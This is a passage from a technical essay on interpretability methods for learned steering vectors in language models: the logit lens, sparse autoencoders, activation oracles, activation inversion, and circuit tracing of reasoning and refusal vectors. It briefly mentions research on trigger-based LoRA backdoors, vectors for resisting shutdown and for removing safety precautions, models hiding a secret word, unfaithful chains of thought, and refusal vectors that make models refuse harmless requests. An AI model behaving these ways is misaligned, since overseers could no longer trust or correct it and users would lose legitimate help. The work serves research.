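and J_ℓ v₀ = 0 implies J_{ℓ+1}(Dv₀) = 0. Whatever the layer turns v₀ into is therefore in the next null space too, and following it upward through the network will not expose it.

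The guarantees for sparse shifts, environments and independence all concern how activations move when a concept changes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, they would at best recover the mean difference, (10, 1), whereas a norm penalty on a trained vector would lead to (0, 1). The norm penalty also singles out one vector, but that vector doesn't describe how activations move when the concept changes.

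## Reading learned vectors with vocabularies, sparse features and explainer models

A model's outputs rarely single out one vector, but a researcher can also try to read a trained vector directly. The logit lens turns it into a list of tokens, a sparse autoencoder into a list of labelled features, and an explainer model into sentences. For many learned vectors, these tools recover the concept from the numbers alone, which supports one of the claims in the concept reading. However, a vector can be readable for reasons that have little to do with the model's concepts.

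### Nearest tokens to a reasoning vector

Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors they had trained on grade-school maths problems with a reward for correct answers. For each layer, they computed the cosine between the vector and every token's row of the output matrix, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest values. They then asked another language model, OpenAI's o3, to translate the foreign tokens and group subsets of the list into topics. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the topics included these:

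| Layer | Topic | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Source code and testing | "tostring", "ComponentFixture", ".SQL" |
| 2 | People and places | "Antonio", "Pelosi", "Switzerland" |
| 17 | Accuracy and logical necessity | "correctness", "precision", "confirmation" |
| 30 | Causes and contrasts | "Because", "Therefore", "However" |

Sinii and colleagues call the vectors highly interpretable. They suggest that the model checks its reasoning steps around layer 17 and connects statements around layer 30. They were surprised by the programming words at layer 2 and propose that the model uses structural similarities between code and mathematical notation. They attribute the names to the characters and places in the word problems.

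The explanations for layer 2 are too easy to find. If the list had contained words for food, one could have explained them by noting that many of the problems are about apples and cakes. The procedure also favours finding topics, because o3 was told to look for them and could leave out any token that did not fit.

A random vector would also produce a list of nearest tokens. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and the typical cosine between random vectors at its width is 0.016. If the rows of the output matrix pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07, and the fiftieth best about 0.05. But tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows, so a random vector near "correct" is also near "correctness" and its translations. Even a meaningless list would therefore contain groups of related words. The published table omits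 the tokens' cosines, so it does not show how far the trained vectors' cosines exceed those of random vectors.

The obvious control is to put random vectors through the same procedure, including the grouping by o3, and ask someone to pick out the trained vectors' word lists without being told which they are. Vectors trained on an unrelated task would be a better comparison, because they share whatever general properties training produces. Repeating the training with new random seeds would also show whether the checking words return at layer 17. Sinii and colleagues report none of these controls. The words at layers 17 and 30 look too relevant to be accidental, but I would not rely much on the reading at layer 2.

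The lens is also least reliable at layer 2, because nearly all of the model's 32 layers come after it and can transform the vector. At layer 30 few layers remain, so the tokens describe fairly well how the vector changes the output scores. But a vector that directly raises the scores of "Because" and "Therefore" may have nothing to do with reasoning inside the model. In an extreme case, a later study of reasoning vectors found that a last-layer vector worked largely by making "To" a more likely first word.

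The results for other learned vectors are mixed. Wang and colleagues could read their vectors for risk and safety but not those for cities or functions.

### Why a sparse autoencoder misreads a steering vector

A sparse autoencoder seems better suited to the job, since its dictionary has directions for many properties that no single token expresses. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an input x, the encoder computes the amount of each feature i as

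fᵢ = σ( wᵢᵀx + bᵢ )

where wᵢ and bᵢ are trained and σ sets small and negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions in these amounts, usually with a constant of its own. One might expect to put in a steering vector as x and read off the labels of the largest features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explained why this goes wrong. Their main example was a contrastive direction for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B, built from 340 pairs of prompts.

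The first problem is that a steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so wᵢᵀx is small and the constant bᵢ determines which features are strongest. Mayne and colleagues tested this by giving the autoencoder a vector of zeros, which contains no features. Four of its five strongest features were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector, so the labels for that vector mostly reflected the autoencoder's constants. The top feature had an activation of 89.1 for the zero vector and 95.0 for the corrigibility vector.

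Making the vector longer does not solve the problem, because ordinary activations have a large component, m, that is present whatever the text is about. During training, the encoder learns constants bᵢ that cancel m's contribution. For example, a feature might have wᵢᵀm = −90 and bᵢ = 90, so that average text gives zero. A contrastive direction v lacks m, because subtracting one mean from the other removes it. If wᵢᵀv = 1, the encoder outputs 91 for v and 110 for a vector 20 times as long. Both outputs indicate a strong feature, although the vector barely contains it.

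The last difficulty is that the autoencoder cannot give a feature a negative amount. A steering vector may work partly by reducing a feature, and in the corrigibility data 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts were more active on the negative set. The autoencoder sets such features to zero and can also activate a different feature in their place. For example, one feature that was strong on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either set. Moving away from the first feature means moving toward the second, so the second appeared in the decomposition although it had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

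Learned vectors probably have the same problems. The residual stream already contains m, so we have no reason to expect gradient descent to add it to the vector. Training can also reduce the loss by lowering a feature as well as by raising one.

Some researchers have tried to get around this by keeping the dictionary of features but replacing the encoder with an optimiser that looks for a small set of directions whose sum approximates the vector. This removes the constants, but the method must still handle negative amounts and features that point in opposite directions. Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the activations from positive and negative examples separately and subtracting the results. In the numerical example, the encoder would receive m + v and m, and the difference between its outputs would be the correct value of 1. A learned vector has no positive and negative examples,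 but one could encode the residual stream with and without the vector on the same prompts. The result would then depend on the prompts, and a strong vector could still push the stream outside the range the autoencoder was trained on.

Hiramatsu and colleagues avoided unusual inputs by training their autoencoder on differences between activations. They left out the decoder's constant and did not subtract the average from the data, so the features alone have to add up to each difference. The method is hard to apply to a single learned vector because it needs thousands of differences to find the parts they have in common. An autoencoder trained on one learned vector could store that vector as its only feature.

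### A vector that reads as function words and as "YES"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies both tools to the same learned vector and gets different answers. The paper studies a test in which researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B, the main model, sometimes said yes and named the concept. Under the standard prompt, it never reported an injected thought when there was none.

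The researchers then trained a second vector, a constant bias on the output of one feed-forward network, to improve these reports. They trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would report detecting a thought about the word when a concept was injected, and deny detecting one otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the best bias vector, at layer 29 of 62, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 54.7 points, still without false alarms.

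The sparse features with the highest projection onto the layer-29 vector were for function words and delimiters. Projection doesn't use the encoder, so it avoids the problem of the constants. The logit lens showed a general direction for "YES" that became prominent in layers 33 to 36. Neither reading included anything about thoughts, injection or self-report, and someone who had only these readings could hardly have guessed what the vector was for.

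"YES" at least suggests a mechanism. The same study found features in later layers that promote the answer "No" by default, and a push toward "Yes" could counteract them. Even a constant bias toward the "Yes" token can improve detection without causing false alarms. Suppose the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is −10 without an injected concept and −3 with one, so the model answers "No" both times. Adding 5 changes the differences to −5 and +2, and the model now answers correctly both times.

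A push toward "Yes" does not explain the whole effect. In another test, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. That push should help little here, yet the bias vector still raised the rate of correct names by 21.9 points.

The researchers say the tools disagree because they rank by different quantities. A feature's projection onto the vector corresponds to ∂A/∂s, how strongly the feature's activation A responds to the steering strength s. They associate the logit lens with ∂L/∂A, the feature's influence on a measure of the output L, such as the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", although the lens covers only the direct path. A feature can rank high on one measure and low on the other. If a function-word feature rises by 10 per unit of steering but changes the output by only 0.01 per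 unit of activation, it contributes 0.1 to the change in output. A feature that rises by 0.5 and changes the output by 2 per unit of activation contributes 1.

Their method, steering attribution, multiplies the two quantities. For all the features at one layer, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂s = Σ ( ∂L/∂A ) ( ∂A/∂s ) + a remainder

where the remainder is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Both derivatives change as steering gets stronger, so the researchers integrate the product from zero to the full strength S and divide by the total change in L:

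importance of a feature = (1/ΔL) ∫₀^S ( ∂L/∂A ) ( ∂A/∂s ) ds

A similar formula with three derivatives measures how much of one feature's contribution passes through another, and these measurements form a graph of the route from the vector to the answer. With "bread" injected and the bias vector on, part of the route ran from a feature for food preferences, through features for clauses and for the boundaries of answers, to one for tokens that precede affirmative responses. The main feature that normally promotes "No" lost its importance, and features in layers 58 to 61 became more important. The same changes appeared for all 28 concepts tested.

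In these graphs, though, s is the strength of the injected concept and the bias vector stays fixed, so the graphs show how the bias vector changes the model's handling of "bread". They do not break the bias vector's own effect into features, which would be the natural way to decide between the function-word and "YES" readings. The two readings are also not quite comparable, because the "YES" direction was most prominent a few layers above the vector that worked best.

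The study concludes that the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively when asked about its internal state. The vector made these answers much shorter but left ordinary conversation and reasoning problems largely unchanged. The effect did not extend to self-knowledge in general. The model's ability to detect hallucinations changed by less than one point on two tasks and fell by three points on a third, and its chains of thought became substantially less likely to mention hints that had influenced its answers. This evidence comes mostly from running the model with the vector, and the readings alone would not have supported the conclusion.

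### Models trained to explain activations

Explainer models try to replace lists of tokens and features with plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several language models to answer questions about the activations of the original. An oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

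h ← h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so a short steering vector causes no special difficulty, but rescaling also removes the difference between weak and strong vectors from the oracle's input. The roughly one million training examples covered answering questions about system prompts, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activations.

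None of these examples were learned vectors. The closest test used the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice and the original model. The oracle did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task, and both typically identified the subject of the fine-tuning. In another test, the target models were trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the older tools that read activations.

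Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and usually give an answer even when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that answers are often vague, and that an oracle can succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that. A learned vector has no nearby text to reconstruct, so an oracle that has learned to do this may well invent some. Bauer and colleagues reduced vagueness substantially by using better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection, but their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

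It therefore matters whether we can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles, 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each combination. The table gives the range across the four oracles for three of the measures. The last column is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a measure that scores 0.5 is no better than chance.

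| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes when asked | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number is useless, since one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among samples is much better and can also be used to filter answers. On the same kind of task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples shared, but this left just 19.4% of the cases. Scoring a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than any of the 20 words, and in a third to a half of those cases the oracle still scored the right word highest among the candidates.

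All these figures are for ordinary activations. Agreement measures whether an oracle gives consistent answers, and an oracle could consistently make the same mistake about a learned vector unlike anything in its training data.

A natural-language autoencoder, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, consists of two copies of a model trained without questions or labels. One copy writes an explanation of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards explanations that lead to an accurate reconstruction. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the explanations become more informative during training, although the objective doesn't require them to be readable. The reward depends on what the second copy can decode, which may differ from what a person would understand from the same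 words.

### Finding text that activates a learned vector

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, developed a third kind of explainer and tested it on learned vectors. Their model does not describe a direction. It writes text x that should produce that direction in the original model, and its reward is

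s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos( v, hₜ(x) )

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. One can check the result by running the original model on the text, without trusting a judge or a second network. The inversion model started as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and trained on ordinary activations and sparse-autoencoder directions at layer 42, but not on steering vectors.

The test used 334 contrastive directions for AxBench concepts and 119 learned vectors for behaviours such as narcissism or resisting shutdown. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the learned vectors with the preference loss of Cao and colleagues, typically on about 350 pairs of statements. A language model then read eight texts from a given method and had to pick the right concept from ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

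| Source of the texts | Contrastive directions | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untrained model with the same injection | 19.5% | 13.2% |

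(The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that takes an average effect of the later layers into account. The judge saw a summary of its top ten tokens.)

Most of these learned vectors are clearly readable. The result is stronger than it looks because the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites, so a method that always found the right subject but guessed the direction would score only 50%. The Jacobian lens made this kind of mistake on a vector for wanting to remove safety precautions. The tokens it returned included "freedom" and "restrictions", which the judge took as support for oversight.

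The inversion model's texts identified 93 of the 119 vectors in all eight separate sets of texts. They identified the other 26 about 25% of the time on average. Some learned vectors are therefore nearly unreadable even with the best tools.

The learned vectors' lower scores don't show that they are harder to read than contrastive ones, because the two groups cover different concepts and their tests used different kinds of wrong candidates. A fair comparison would need contrastive directions for the same 119 behaviours, which the researchers did not build.

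The results also bear on whether ordinary activations vary along a learned vector. The web search, which used no explainer, took the passages whose activations in the unsteered model had the highest cosine with the vector, and the judge could identify the behaviour from them about half the time. The judge identified it more often from the inversion model's texts, and the unsteered model's activations on those texts can be checked against the vector in the same way. Many of these learned vectors therefore have some component along directions that are active when a text expresses the behaviour. This differs from the faithfulness and style studies, where learned vectors were almost perpendicular to contrastive ones. However, the web search tests only the passages with the highest cosines, which may express the concept even if the vector separates ordinary examples poorly, and even the highest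 cosine may be low.

The untrained model received the same vector in the same way as the inversion model but scored close to chance, so the inversion model is unlikely to have simply written whatever the injected vector steered it to write. However, the steered model's own texts identified the learned vectors at least as well as any explainer did. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best for identification, which gives steering a slight advantage in this comparison. Even so, matching steering's score does not show that an explainer detects anything beyond the vector's effect on the output.

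All 119 vectors were trained with the same preference loss, in one model, at one layer. That loss uses each vector with both signs, which may favour directions with a clear opposite. Nobody has run the same test on vectors trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss or with a reward for correct answers.

Concepts about a text's form are also harder to read than topics. For the AxBench vectors about code and mathematics, the inversion model's accuracy fell to 69.5% and 42.1%. Given a direction for structured lists, the model wrote lists, but their items were political and the judge based its decision on the content. Similarly, when given the directions of a sparse autoencoder, the inversion model failed to activate 29% of the features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. A trained vector that changes the layout of an answer could easily be misread as a vector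 about politics.

### What readability proves

A vector added to the residual stream reaches the output matrix directly as well as through the later layers. Apart from the final rescaling, this direct path adds αuᵀv to the score of the token with output row u. If the target texts often begin with "Yes", moving v toward the row for "Yes" may be the easiest way to lower the loss. "Yes" would then show up clearly through the lens, but the vector would be a token bias with no role in the model's reasoning. We should therefore expect readable tokens whether a learned vector encodes a concept or acts as a small fine-tune.

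De Schamphelaere and colleagues also provide an example with explainers. They trained rank-1 LoRAs to produce a short list of words after a trigger, for instance "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of Norway. The direction that such a LoRA writes into the stream is also a learned vector. When the triggers were ordinary words, 85% of the inversion model's texts contained at least one of the listed words. The vector is very readable even though training had just installed the link between Norway and rage. The texts recovered the output that the LoRA promotes, which used concepts of rage and hate that the model already had.

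A vector that the logit lens cannot read can still encode a concept. Let v be perpendicular to the output row u for "sorry", and suppose a later layer adds (vᵀh)u to the stream. The lens gives "sorry" a score of zero for v, but the steered model apologises. Researchers have found learned refusal vectors that become readable only after attention has transformed them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that alignment with the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works, but it treats the presence of a concept as a separate question. In one of its three regimes, the activations contain the concept but are not aligned with the output, and mean-difference vectors fail. The lens therefore predicts effects on the output better than it detects representations.

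The identification rates also come from multiple-choice tests with ten candidates, and an auditor who finds an unknown vector has no such list. Removing the list of 20 words from the activation oracles' test lowered their accuracy from 53–65% to 22–43%. Free descriptions of learned vectors would probably be right less often than the 84% or 86% in the table.

A reading is more convincing if it predicts the result of an intervention. To test a suspected token bias, one could remove the vector's components along the output rows of its top tokens and measure the effect of what remains. If the introspection vector still improved detection without its "YES" component, token bias would be a poor explanation for the improvement. If the improvement disappeared, a bias towards "YES" would explain most of it, but the better naming of concepts would still need another explanation.

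## What the later layers do with a learned vector

To learn how a vector changes the text, researchers have to follow its effect through the layers above the point where they add it, because reading the vector only shows what its direction resembles. Two studies do this in detail, one for vectors trained by reward to improve mathematical reasoning and one for refusal vectors. The mechanism depends heavily on depth. At the last layer, a learned vector does little more than make certain words more likely. In the middle layers, learned and contrastive vectors for refusal work through largely the same connections, although it is less clear what that implies about concepts.

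### The two parts of attention

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two parts. The QK circuit, named after queries and keys, sets how much each position attends to each earlier one. The OV circuit, named after outputs and values, determines what the head copies from them. Leaving aside normalisation, the head's output at position t is

oₜ = Σⱼ Aₜⱼ W_OV hⱼ

where the attention weights Aₜⱼ come from the QK circuit and add up to 1, and W_OV is a fixed matrix. If every position receives the same steering vector, the sum becomes

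Σⱼ Aₜⱼ W_OV (hⱼ + αv) = Σⱼ Aₜⱼ W_OV hⱼ + α W_OV v

When researchers steer every position, the added term does not depend on the text or on which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit therefore maps one constant vector to another. The steering vector can still change the attention weights A through the queries and keys, and that effect depends on the prompt. If researchers steer only some positions, the added term depends on how much attention those positions receive.

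### The last layer and the word "To"

In their study of reasoning vectors, where orthogonal replacements performed worse than the originals, Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one at a time and starting from zero. With random sampling, as in training, the unsteered Qwen model averaged 14.3% over six maths benchmarks, and full fine-tuning raised this to 43.8%. A vector at the last layer alone reached 29.4%, about half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

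No layer processes this vector further, so it can only shift the token scores, and it shifts them by almost the same amounts every time. The logit lens, which is most reliable at this depth, shows "To" as the closest token, with a cosine of 0.37. Random vectors of this width typically have a cosine of 0.017.

The vector is present throughout the answer, but it raises the probability of "To" mainly at the first word. This is because, under the softmax, adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 20. At the first word, where "To" might start with a probability of 10%, that raises the probability to about 69%, but in the middle of a sentence, where it might start at 0.001%, the probability rises to only 0.02%.

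Sinii and colleagues checked that the first word matters by putting "To" at the start of the answer and letting the unsteered model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The unsteered model could evidently do better at the maths if it began its answer differently.

The Llama results are similar but weaker. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, against 26.4% for full fine-tuning. Its closest tokens were "final" and "Step", with cosines of 0.12 and 0.11, and it mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word. Starting the answer with "Step" also helped, and worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most likely token, perhaps because the vector keeps promoting "Step" later in the answer, where it does harm. Vectors trained on a different set of problems again favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in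 Llama.

At this depth, the vector is better described as a very small fine-tune. It biases the vocabulary toward a word that opens a solution well, rather than encoding a concept of reasoning.

### One layer earlier

A vector added just before the last layer scored 36.9% in Qwen, so the last layer makes it considerably more useful. That layer computes, again without normalisation,

y = x + Attention(x), then z = y + FFN(y)

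where FFN is the feed-forward network. Sinii and colleagues moved the trained vector to different points in this computation. Added to z, it skipped the whole layer and scored about as well as the last-layer vector. Added to y, it skipped only attention and kept more than half of its gain. The feed-forward network is thus responsible for much of the difference between the two layers.

Feeding the vector to the values of one head recovered the rest of the gain, while feeding it to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference. Since the value path turns a constant into another constant, this is equivalent to adding v + W_OV v after attention. A vector trained from scratch there reached 38.8%, so the gain doesn't depend on attention at this layer.

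In the text, the vector again made "To" more likely as the first word. It also made line breaks and Python comment markers more likely, and in places it replaced "solution" with "calculations". Sinii and colleagues suggest that words such as "calculations" keep the model from ending its answer too early. This effect resembles a habit of working through problems more than the choice of an opening word does, but the vector still acts largely by making particular tokens more likely.

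In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the vector's gain. No single head accounted for the rest, so the vector may use several heads together. But a vector trained after attention did almost as well without them, scoring 19.9% compared with 20.1% for the original.

### How the shift changes on the way up

Vectors trained at most layers gave similar accuracy, possibly because an early vector travels up the residual stream and reaches a later layer as the vector that training would have found there. Sinii and colleagues tested this by recording the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at each later layer and comparing it with the vector trained at that layer.

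In Qwen, adding a vector at layer 14 caused a shift at layer 15 whose average cosine with the vector trained there was 0.53. The cosine fell to 0.37 at layer 16, 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.05 at layer 25. The shift from a vector added at layer 0 was nearly orthogonal to the trained vectors throughout the second half of the network. The shifts also varied more from token to token at later layers, although they always kept a component shared across tokens.

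Sinii and colleagues conclude that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. The cosines don't establish this, because the shift and the gradient pass through a layer differently. Suppose a linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix D, and let g be the direction in the layer's output that lowers the loss fastest. A vector trained above the layer first moves along g. A vector trained below it first moves along Dᵀg, which the layer turns into DDᵀg. If D multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and g = (1, 10), the lower vector's shift leaves the layer along (100, 10). Its cosine with g is only 0.20, although both vectors act on the same later computation. Over ten layers, the cosine could easily fall close to zero.

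Vectors learned at neighbouring layers in Qwen were similar, even though each came from a separate training run. In 25 of the 27 neighbouring pairs, the shift that the lower vector produced at the upper layer had a cosine between 0.31 and 0.68 with the upper vector. The learned directions were therefore not arbitrary picks from many equally good ones. The vectors for Python functions differed much more between runs, possibly because they started from random values.

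The vectors' effects also converged by the end of the last layer, where the average shifts caused by vectors at all the earlier layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The shift caused by the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with them. Training for the same reward would tend to produce similar final shifts, so this convergence doesn't show that the vectors produce them through the same computations.

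Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen were exceptions to the pattern, scoring only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, and inserting the vector just after that step largely restored the accuracy. A model is unlikely to lose a reasoning concept for two layers and then regain it, so how well a trained vector works at a given layer depends partly on details of the network unrelated to what the model represents there.

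Another question is how long the later layers need the vector. Shih and colleagues added function vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. When they subtracted a vector soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared. If the first few layers after the addition had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. This test would be just as easy to run on learned vectors.

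### Vectors moved to related models

If a learned vector amplifies something already in the model, it should also work in close relatives of that model. Sinii and colleagues tested this by moving sets of vectors, one per layer, between the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of the same model. The table gives average accuracy in percent for seven of these tests.

| Vectors from | Added to | No vectors | Moved vectors | Own vectors |
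|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, other prompt template | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 |

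In the main set of 14 transfers, the moved vectors produced between −34% and 94% of the gain from the model's own vectors, with a median of 34%. The −34% is a loss of one point on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose own vectors gained only three points. Sinii and colleagues conclude that further training largely preserves the directions that improve maths, which is a stronger claim than a median of 34% supports.

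Some of the vectors seem to have corrected for an unfamiliar prompt format more than they improved reasoning in general. The two Llama rows compare the instruction-tuned model's scores under two prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each problem. With the template used for the base model, it scored only 3.3%, and the base model's vectors raised this to 17.0%. With the other template, it scored 11.8% without the vectors, and the same vectors didn't help at all.

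Even if a vector still worked in a fine-tuned version of the model, that would be weak evidence that it encodes a concept. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its original weights, so its later layers should respond to any direction much as the original model's do, whether or not that direction represents a concept.

### Tracing refusal through the middle layers

Researchers usually add steering vectors in the middle layers, so many later layers process them. Cheng and colleagues traced refusal vectors added there in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In Gemma and Llama, they compared a contrastive vector with two learned ones, one trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss and the other with the preference loss of Wu and colleagues. They added all three at the same layer, layer 15 in Gemma and layer 12 in Llama. Without steering, the models answered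 almost all of a set of harmless requests. With any one of the vectors added, they refused at least 97% of those requests.

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of the network carry such an effect. Researchers run the model in two conditions, usually two different prompts, then copy one internal value from the first run into the second and measure how much the output changes. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the same text with and without steering. They patched edges, which are the contributions that one component's output makes to a later component's input through the residual stream.

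Testing tens of thousands of edges one at a time would be slow, so they used a gradient approximation. For an edge from a component with output u to a component with input w,

importance ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered)ᵀ × average of ∂m/∂w

where m is the score of the token that the steered model would write next minus the score of the token that the unsteered model would write. The average runs over ten steering strengths, from near zero to full. They applied this at every position of a whole response, skipping positions where the steered and unsteered models agreed on the next token.

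The most important edges that connect the steering layer to the output form a circuit. To test a circuit C, Cheng and colleagues steered the model but held every edge outside C at its unsteered value. They then computed

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where M is the set of all edges and ∅ the empty set. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit carries the full effect. About 900 of Gemma's 8,790 edges were enough to reach 0.85, and 8% to 11% of the edges in the other two models. The edges left out of a circuit carried almost nothing on their own.

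The three vectors gave very similar circuits, although their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. A larger circuit for one vector consistently contained about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for another. If the larger circuit had 14% of all edges, the overlap expected by chance would be 14%. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit, whereas a random circuit of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1.

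The learned vectors were not completely independent of the contrastive vector, because some of the responses used to train them came from the model while the contrastive vector was steering it. Morgulis and Hewitt found with number sequences that training on a steered model's output can recover the vector that steered it. Training on the steered responses may therefore have made the learned vectors more like the contrastive one.

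### Attention patterns and copied values

Cheng and colleagues froze parts of the computation to separate the QK and OV circuits. Before each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran the steered model with the stored weights in place of its own. They froze the values that the heads copy in the same way. In two other tests, they subtracted the vector just before it entered the value path or the feed-forward networks. This removes the vector's direct effect on that part but leaves any indirect effects. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the steered models still refused.

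| Part kept free of steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention weights (QK) | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Copied values (OV) | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Direct effect on feed-forward networks | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 8.83% and freezing the values reduced it by 64%, averaged over these results and a second set with the vector's sign reversed. The refusal vector therefore works mostly by changing what the heads copy, and barely by changing which positions they attend to. This does not hold for all steering vectors, since the learned backdoor vector stopped responding to its trigger once its effect on the queries was removed.

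All the freezing tests used the contrastive vector, so the evidence for the learned vectors comes from their circuits. In Gemma, 46% of all possible edges lead to queries, but at most one of the 100 most important edges did so for either learned vector, and none led to keys. In Llama, edges to queries made up 58% of all possible edges but only 6.5% and 9.0% of the 1,000 most important edges for the two learned vectors. Freezing the attention weights would therefore probably matter little for the learned vectors too, though nobody has tested this.

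### An unreadable vector becomes readable

Because the value path turns one constant into another, researchers can compute in advance what each head will add to the stream in response to a steering vector. Cheng and colleagues extended the derivation to include normalisation, which multiplies the vector entry by entry with trained weights γ and divides by the current size of the activation. Head h then adds a positive multiple of

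W_OV (γ ⊙ v)

which they call its steering value vector. The multiple depends on the text but the direction does not, so the logit lens gives the same ranking of tokens for every prompt.

The vector trained on Gemma with the language-modelling loss was unreadable by itself, and its nearest tokens were fragments such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After head 1 of layer 16 transformed it, 13 of the top 20 tokens were forms of words for prohibiting or preventing. The same head gave similar words for the other two vectors. Llama's contrastive vector was also unreadable by itself and partly readable after attention, so unreadability isn't specific to learned vectors.

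The results for other heads were less convincing. The published selection of words for head 7 of layer 17 is "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list of 20 begins with "ciudad" and consists mostly of word fragments. One head in the last layer produced words about harm for two of the vectors but not for the one trained with the language-modelling loss. Head 6 of layer 17 worked against refusal, and its output became readable only when the researchers reversed its sign. Cheng and colleagues think this suggests that steering is inefficient, because a vector that expresses a concept through some heads can express the opposite through others.

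The words come from the product of v and a frozen matrix, so they could reflect either v or the matrix. If a head writes mainly along one direction, and that direction means "forbidden", then half of all random vectors would produce the same words and the other half would produce them with the sign reversed. Passing random vectors through head 1 of layer 16 would show how specific the words are to v, but the study reports no such test.

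### The same entries in different vectors

Cheng and colleagues also tested which of a vector's entries matter. They measured how sensitive m was to each entry, using the average gradient, and set the entries with the least influence to zero. Most of the steering effect remained when they set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. With the vector learned with the language-modelling loss, Llama still refused every harmless request when only about 65 of the 3,072 entries were left.

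The surviving entries of the contrastive and learned vectors overlapped far more than expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues infer from this that different methods converge on a small shared subspace. But they ranked the entries by the gradient, which depends on the later layers and the output tokens. The vector affects the gradient only by slightly changing the model's state. Three unrelated vectors could therefore have similar lists of surviving entries if they led to similar text. Two vectors could also share all their surviving entries but have opposite signs in half of them.

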